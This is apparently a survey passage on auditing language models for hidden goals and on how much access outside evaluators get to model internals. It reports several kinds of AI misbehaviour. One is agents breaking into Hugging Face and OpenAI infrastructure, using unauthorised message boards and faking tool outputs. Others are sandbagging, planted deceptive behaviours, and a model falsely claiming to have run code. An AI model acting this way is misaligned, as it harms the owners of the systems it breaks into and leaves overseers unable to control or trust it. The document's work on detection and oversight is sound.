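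*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to compare a fine-tuned model with a reference. The first reduces the difference between their weights to its strongest component. It worked much better than earlier methods on the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the transcript-trained ones. The second amplifies differences between the two models' word scores and did about as well as the first. Its reference can be the suspect model itself with a safety prompt, so an auditor would need the word scores but not the weights or an earlier checkpoint.

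Fine-tuning can also test for a specific suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random share $p$ of the adapter's weights. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. They compared the result with ordinary training of the whole adapter:

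$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

Here $e$ is a score for how strongly the model $M$ shows the behaviour after $t$ training steps. A ratio near 1 means training a few weights worked as well as training all of them.

The researchers screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama, and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the adapter, and it needed only 200 examples of related behaviour. It also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the adapter's weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

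This test takes little computing power, but the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have permission to fine-tune. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Stronger investigators and unplanted behaviours

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when AuditBench appeared, and a better investigator might make better use of the tools' evidence. The closest test of this, in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used a different task. Models had to find odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and establish their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

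Another model then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript with access to SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool did not help either.

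The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. Descriptions from the autoencoder included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This problem resembles the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, but it persisted with far more capable models. But predicting the effect of an edit is a narrower task than finding a hidden goal, and the rules did not allow steering or other interventions.

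Black-box questioning may also account for some of the gains attributed to internal access. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark of planted behaviours, controls for this by giving every method the same ten questions and answers from the model. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. Otherwise, internal access helped only when a tool could isolate the features that determined the decision. Black-box questioning may likewise explain any gains from AuditBench's steering vector, which is built from prefilled replies and pushes a model towards what it would write if the auditor had prefilled its answer.

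Editing prompts is also inexpensive for an auditor who can query a model freely. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs $1 to $2 in fees for Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper open model.

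## How far access, data and computing power can replace one another

An outside auditor usually has to negotiate for each kind of access, so it helps to know how much a refusal would weaken the audit and whether something else could make up for it. Goyal and colleagues published the most direct measurement of this in November 2026. They varied access to the model, the amount of data, and the size of the auditor's own classifier together, and measured how well an audit worked with each combination.

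### Curves of equal audit quality

The method produces something like a contour map. The researchers choose a property whose true value they know and a score for how well an audit measures it. They then train a probe, in this case a small neural network, to carry out the audit with access level $\ell$, $n$ queries or transcripts, and $p$ parameters. After repeating this for every combination on a grid, they draw curves through the combinations that give the same quality:

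$$\{(\ell, n, p) : P(\ell, n, p) = c\}$$

where $P$ is the best score the researchers achieved with those resources and $c$ is a chosen level. If one curve joins a point with much data and little access to a point with little data and much access, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra data does nothing. $P$ is only a lower limit, because a better method might get more out of the same resources.

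The researchers start with a probe that reads the model's output. They then give it access to the score behind that output, and after that to the hidden layers, working backward. At each step, they freeze what the probe has already learned and train a new block to read the added information.

### Fairness gaps

In the first case, the auditor estimates how differently a classifier treats two groups. The measure is the gap between its average predictions for them:

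$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for a person with features $x$, and $A$ is the person's group. If a hiring model accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, penalising the gap in some and rewarding it in others so that the gaps varied widely. The probe took between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses as input, and estimated the gap for a classifier it had not been trained on.

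More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Access to internals adds little because the gap between the two groups' average predictions is a property of the outputs. An auditor who can query the model freely can compare those averages without a probe. With 50 yes-or-no predictions per group, the standard error of that comparison is at most 0.10, and with 5,000 per group it is at most 0.01.

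The benefit of a larger probe therefore comes partly from the experiment's design, which required a network to learn a calculation that an auditor could do in a spreadsheet. Some of the smallest probes also had very few neurons. With 100 queries, the main version of the probe took 5,450 numbers as input, so the smallest "500-parameter" probe had only one neuron per layer and still needed 5,457 parameters.

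### False responses

In the second case, a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted, for example to hide how the model treats a certain kind of applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this test. To make the substitution hard to spot, they chose the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

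A probe given only a classifier's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone could be the answer to almost any input, so the probe could detect a wrong "yes" only by learning how that particular classifier behaves.

Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. More data helped only when the probe had access to more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 query points per classifier.

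These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes trained on a single query point, which did little better than chance. Detection also depends on how careful the developer is. In another version of the test, where the confidence of the two predictions was not matched, the substitutes tended to have scores close to zero, and the score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

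The experiment did not cover a developer who fabricates activations. Every activation the probe saw was genuine but came from the wrong input.

### Lies and the value of one hidden layer

For the third case, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts from Liars' Bench. In each transcript, a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". The probe's input included the user's question and the reply, but not the system prompt. It received the text as a compressed word count, the log-probabilities as eight summary numbers, and each hidden layer as an average over the reply, compressed to 256 numbers. The first hidden layer it received was 97% of the way through the model.

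The table gives average AUROCs for the largest probes, which had 30,000 parameters per block.

| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

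On average, access to the first hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The best results required both hidden-layer access and a large number of transcripts.

Whether data can replace the layer depends on the model, however:

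| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Thirty times as much data more than made up for the missing layer on Mistral and made up for it on Gemma, but fell far short on Qwen. An auditor who relied on the Mistral result when negotiating access to Qwen would give up too much.

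A single layer may be even more useful than the first table suggests. The researchers also fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the uncompressed version of the first layer, together with the text and log-probabilities. With 3,000 transcripts, it reached at least 0.994 on every model, matching or beating the same method with six compressed layers. Much of what the extra layers seemed to add may therefore have been information that compression had removed from the first.

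The compressed version discloses only about 1.5 MB of data, made up of 256 16-bit numbers for each of 3,000 replies. Running the transcripts through all four models to collect the activations took 2.4 GPU-hours.

### What the layer told the probe

The 0.13 gain is partly due to how weak the text reader was. A word count cannot check whether Bishkek is a city, but a language model reading the same reply could. In the July 2026 lie-detection contest, where strong language models judged the transcripts, the leading teams gained only about 0.02 from access to internals. Denamganaï notes that in several earlier studies, too, white-box access helped less than hoped where the transcript already settled the answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed.

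The model's input included a system prompt with the instruction to deceive, so the layer's activations may also have reflected that instruction. The text-only probe's input did not include it. An auditor who writes the prompts already knows the instruction.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Its five probes were trained on identical replies paired with system prompts that called for either honesty or deception. Four of them scored above 0.95 on a new test of the same type. The best probe scored only 0.706 on a role-playing test, where the content of the reply made it deceptive. Model size may also matter, since a similar probe for Llama 3.3 70B had scored 0.964 on the role-playing test.

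### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then applied their probes, without retraining, to three other settings from Liars' Bench. In these, models denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, or misdescribed their own character. With all the data and all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

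Although increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score on familiar lies, it lowered the average score on new ones by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. Scores on new lies fell in seven of the 11 combinations of model and test set, by as much as 0.157 for Mistral's wrong answers to hazardous questions, and rose in the other four.

More access had mixed effects. When Llama gave wrong answers to hazardous questions, the probe scored 0.41 with text, 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with all the layers. When Mistral denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.41 to 0.68. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a probe can overfit to details in the hidden layers that are specific to the lies in the training data, and that this is less of a risk with only eight log-probability figures.

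The probe for Qwen scored 0.87 on denials of knowledge, but it had apparently learned to recognise denials more than lies. In nearly all the honest replies in that set, the model admitted that it knew the answer. On just the replies that denied knowledge, whether honestly or not, the probe scored 0.62. This lower score is uncertain because only 47 of the denials were honest.

Bad labels may explain part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues checked the source of the hazardous questions with a model that does not refuse requests. It flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked as correct and another 10% as having either no correct answer or several correct or ambiguous ones.

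Other studies found the same failure, so labels probably don't fully explain it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a detector that read one layer ranked instructed lies above truthful replies almost perfectly. It performed at or near chance on lies that two Llama models told without instruction, though the sample was small.

Moustafa and colleagues found that the best layer also depends on the kind of lie. On Mistral, a probe a fifth of the way through the model scored 0.64 on wrong answers to hazardous questions, while one two thirds of the way through usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The deeper probe did better on lies about the model itself. An auditor who asks for a single layer near the output, because that was enough to detect instructed lies, may get the wrong layer for the lies the audit needs to catch.

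### What the three resources stand for

This study measures compute by the number of parameters in the probe, which for the language models ranged from about 1,200 to 30,000 per block. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. Given one hidden layer as input, logistic regression did slightly better than the best neural probe on every model.

This shows that an auditor does not need a large classifier. The study did not vary the compute used to run the audited model, train an activation explainer or search for inputs that cause failures, so computing power may still matter for those tasks. In AuditBench, running large batches of new prompts helped the investigator more than any white-box tool did.

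"Data" means different things in the three cases. In the fairness case, it means queries, which anyone with access to the model can make. For lies, it means labelled transcripts, which are harder to get because someone must establish that the model knew the truth. Liars' Bench includes a statement only if the model had judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts. The 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements per model, so the largest samples mostly repeated the same statements. More varied data might have been a better substitute for access.

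The contour plots somewhat overstate how well the probes perform, because they show only the run that did best on the test set out of 64 for each combination of resources. A real auditor could not identify that run. The lie-detection figures in the tables avoid this problem because they are averages over all 64 runs. For text-only probes with 2,000 parameters and 3,000 transcripts, the best run beat the average by 0.015 to 0.036, too little to change the main pattern. The fairness results rely more on the contour plots than the lie-detection results do.

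A more serious limit is the size of the classifiers in the first two cases, which had five inputs and fewer than 900 weights. These cases illustrate why some audits need access and others do not, but each gain may be much larger or smaller for a language model.

An auditor could not easily draw new curves for each negotiation, because doing so requires full access and known answers, which the auditor lacks. It also takes a lot of computing power. The main experiments for the three cases used about 3,700 GPU-hours, nearly twice what four GPUs provide in three weeks, though training one lie-detection probe at one access level took only about 23 seconds.

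### Negotiating without activations

Suppose a developer refuses to share any activations. What the auditor should ask for instead depends on the audit.

For a fairness audit, the auditor can accept the refusal and ask to run a large number of queries instead, such as 10,000 inputs of the auditor's choice. Records of real decisions would be better still. *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by the auditor who blogs as mathbabe, argues that historical data shows how a system treated actual people, and that an audit has to establish whether something is going wrong, not where in the system.

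Such records can be as hard to get as activations. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* points out that they often contain sensitive personal data and that few organisations give independent researchers access. If the developer also withholds the records, the auditor can still test invented applicants, but the results will describe only that invented population.

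If the developer might send false responses, extra queries and a larger probe do not help as long as it returns only predictions. The auditor should insist on the numerical score behind each prediction, which would expose a careless substitution and give some evidence of a careful one. The auditor could also send the same inputs through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Goyal and colleagues did not test this comparison, and it works only if the public service runs the same model. Without scores or a public version, the study offers no substitute for access.

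To detect lies that a model is prompted to tell, the auditor can ask for log-probabilities, the system prompts and a few thousand labelled transcripts. With these, performance drops from 0.98 to 0.90 on average, though using a capable language model as a judge may recover some of the loss.

Permission to ask follow-up questions would help too. Cooney and colleagues asked models 50 unrelated questions after each reply and gave a classifier the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.84, the same as a probe on one layer's activations. For most models that reason in writing, a judge that read the chain of thought did better than either. The follow-up classifier did no better than guessing on models trained to lie.

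If the developer objects mainly to how much information activations reveal, the auditor could propose receiving only a compressed average of one layer's activations, which is 256 numbers per reply.

Access to activations may do little to help an auditor detect an unfamiliar kind of lie, because probes trained on other lies often fail. The auditor should therefore ask for labelled examples, such as lies the developer has confirmed in its own testing, or for a copy of the model trained to lie about a subject the auditor chooses. The developer cannot provide labelled examples of lies about a secret it has not discovered.

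## What access outside evaluators have been given

Outside evaluators still rarely ask the developers of the leading closed models for activations. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluations in January 2026 and concluded that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators and developers have mostly argued over more basic terms, such as whether evaluators can test a model before its release, how many days they get, and who decides what they may publish.

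### Access levels and the EU's standard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" model access, information and time. For most evaluations, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. It is much less specific about access. "Appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to match these standards.

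| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies before release, with the raw chain of thought; copies saved during training; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, general statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, safety-filter responses | Also internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
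| AL3 | Also full activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a custom error measure | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Most inspections of a model's internals require AL3. With AL1, an evaluator can question the model, have a judge read its chain of thought and compare replies from different checkpoints. AL2 also allows the one-example fine-tuning test that convinced the UK team that Cedar was sandbagging. Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and activation explainers all require AL3, because AL2 gives no access to activations. A copy of the weights is not listed under AL3, so an evaluator might need separate permission for the noise test.

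Under the Code, best practice means what model providers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. This standard is partly circular, because evaluators cannot cite existing practice to request activations while no developer shares them. If even one developer did, every evaluator would have a stronger case. Charnock and colleagues suggest that signatories could offer activations to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging, but they do not read the Code as requiring this. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

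Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in the same month, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-4, the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. By this measure, even the best audits so far could not rule out that a developer had supplied a doctored model.

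The public record describes a few collaborations, as of December 2025, in which government institutes received chains of thought or internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". This record is incomplete because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and developers' reports sometimes don't name them. An evaluator could have received deeper access than anyone has disclosed.

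### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the Code's four working weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much before release that the results no longer apply to the released version.

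If an evaluator did receive activations, interpreting the results within a week would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Fitting a probe takes minutes, and even an activation oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model trains in about a day on four GPUs. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team misjudged three of its five models even after spending 48 person-hours on each.

Government institutes have had deeper access to safety filters. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of the classifiers that screen requests and replies. They also shared the classifiers' scores and details of their design and known weaknesses. The scores come from the filter, so evaluators can't use them to learn what the model itself represents, though Charnock and colleagues count access to such scores as grey-box.

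Even ordinary customers can sometimes fine-tune a model. They have been able to train GPT-4o on their own data through a commercial service. An auditor could use such a service to run the one-example test, though the service might reject training examples on dangerous subjects. The results would also come too late to affect the model's release.

Government institutes have a longer record of white-box work on open-weight models than on closed ones, as in the UK institute's lie-detection study and the sandbagging game. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that open-weight models are especially valuable to researchers, who can modify and study them more freely. The UK institute evidently has the skills to inspect a closed model too, if its developer permits it.

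When access is voluntary, developers choose their evaluators as well as what those evaluators see, and they can refuse to let an evaluator test a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1. The decision caused concern within the UK government and the institute, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the leading models. That same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI risks.

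### Reviews of the developers' own evidence

In much of its published work with developers, METR checks the company's argument that a model is safe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report that put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible". With both versions, a reviewer can tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review one of the first AAL-1 audits.

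Anthropic also shared the unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that this report generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its question wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In an updated version, METR (2026) notes that Anthropic had shared a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The case shows that an outside reviewer can find a serious weakness in a safety argument without inspecting any activations.

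METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over one month. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. According to METR (2026), its staff could test internal models and read their chains of thought, and they reviewed non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

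In a smaller project, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A modest audit would have about as much staff time, so a small team can achieve a lot in a few weeks with access to the right systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and findings.

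The two sides agreed on seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, their reasoning and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the attack fitted a broader pattern. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

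The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set might be incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript each one came from. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

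Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they warn that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent four H100s for almost four years. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

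The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack or study its internals. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. With access to the model, someone could have run the saved transcripts through it to recompute the activations from the moments when agents decided to join the attack. Probes or explainers might then have helped check the agents' written reasoning. The results would have been imperfect because many transcripts lacked small parts and about 7% contained tool outputs that the agents had faked.

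OpenAI describes the model as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Evaluators who test only models that are about to be released would never have seen it. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should also cover the AI systems a company uses internally.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought, of which OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether redactions matter, but not what the investigators would have found if they had been free to ask other questions.

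METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator without a legal right of access would face the same conflict.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), responded with a letter setting out its conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories included the computer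 scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked that embedded evaluators have access to the company's board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and the same systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors.

That last condition could be the simplest way for an evaluator to gain access to internals. The evaluator could ask for whatever the company's own safety team uses instead of negotiating for each signal. At Anthropic, that team's methods include steering and natural language autoencoders.

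On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Activations would do little to answer that question, because it concerns the company as a whole.

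### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

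Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

Another person told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Such details can be small. OpenAI removed figures on transcript length from METR's August report, along with part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself. Findings from activations would probably cause more disputes of this kind, because even naming the layer that revealed a hidden goal would disclose something about the model's design. An evaluator could agree in advance to report layers as approximate depths, such as "about two thirds of the way through", which would preserve most of the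 meaning.

### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators respond

Developers have a technical reason to be concerned about their designs, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, calculates scores for about 128,000 tokens from a list of 8,192 numbers. Sets of these scores can therefore vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, and someone who collects enough sets can count the directions to find the length of the list. An evaluator who receives a full activation can find that length by counting the numbers in it.

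Deeper access could also help someone misuse a model. A version without safety training might assist with a cyberattack, and notes on how to get past a filter would help criminals if they leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies might accidentally pass on technical knowledge. Developers also need staff to set up secure access and supervise visitors, which can be difficult close to a release.

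Recent incidents have added to these worries. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The danger came from letting models act as agents. An auditor who only records activations while a model reads fixed text gives it no tools to attack anything.

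Evaluators generally reply that other industries have solved similar problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, security testers and potential acquirers. The last example is particularly relevant because a potential acquirer may also be a competitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and inspections on the developer's premises. Evaluators can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. To save staff time, a company can use standard terms, such as those in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, and appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

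Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers benefit from giving more access, because evaluators with more time and information can repeat doubtful tests and are less likely to exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities. This argument would be more persuasive for access to activations if the methods that read them raised fewer false alarms, such as the one about Maple in the sandbagging game.

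Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a post by Google DeepMind researchers about an evaluation in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators helped assess those risks. As signed, the law does not require developers to hire an auditor or to give evaluators access to a model's internals. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU Code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, a category that would include a hidden goal, but that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only partly.

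Other US states have considered stronger rules. In Illinois, the governor has signed SB 315, which AVERI supported, and MINT Research describes auditors' access to non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. That information could be limited to documents, so the obligation might not cover activations. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

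The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight of the most advanced AI under a civilian-led framework. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, argues that the public could see and question a civilian agency more easily than the national security agencies (Nolan, 2026). The White House has a separate framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but officials told companies in August 2026 that they would not publish it, according to Semafor. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it provides for access to model internals.

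In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors were still at an early stage. Without a rule that guarantees access to internals, an auditor who wants to examine activations or fine-tune a model needs a contract that grants it.

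## Inspecting internals without receiving the weights

An auditor can examine a model's activations without a copy of the weights by running tests on machines that the developer controls or trusts. Only the results leave those machines. Developers have good reason to prefer this arrangement, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole product. Several designs exist, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

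### One request from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to run a lie probe over 3,000 transcripts on a closed model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.3 70B. Combining features of the designs below, the request might go like this:

1. The auditor writes a short program that reads one layer, averages its activations over each reply and multiplies the average by the probe's direction. To test the program, the auditor uses a mock model that accepts the same commands but contains none of the real weights.
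2. The developer reads the program and approves it.
3. The program runs beside the model. Small pieces of code called hooks copy the activations as the chosen layer produces them.
4. A filter compares the output with what the two sides agreed, such as 3,000 numbers rounded to two decimal places, and blocks anything else.
5. The auditor receives the scores, which take up about 6 KB. The activations behind them, about 25 GB, stay where they are.

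If the auditor doesn't have a probe yet, the program can fit one from labelled texts in the same session.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a standard interface for step 3 and a "governed egress pipeline" for step 4. It describes the underlying secure hardware as ready for use, but the interface still needs building and testing.

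### On-site rooms and remote interfaces

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor works in a room at the developer's offices, uses the developer's computers and takes nothing away without permission. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends such "no-export environments", along with logs of each session. The report, which the British defence think tank RUSI published with Google's support, draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists.

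An on-site room suits exploratory work because the auditor can follow up an odd result immediately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluations are common in fields such as nuclear power, but that most outside evaluations of leading AI models have not included access to the developer's live internal systems. METR's recent work inside Anthropic is an exception.

With a remote interface, the auditor sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Software for this already works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute for reading and changing activations, completed a test evaluation in under four and a half minutes on four machines for Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, and in about two minutes on one machine for Gemma 3 27B. The library works only with the residual stream, which is enough for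 probes, steering and activation oracles. A developer could offer the same functions for a closed model.

In both arrangements, the developer can see the auditor's tests, and the auditor has to rely on the developer's word about which program and model produced the results.

### Secure enclaves

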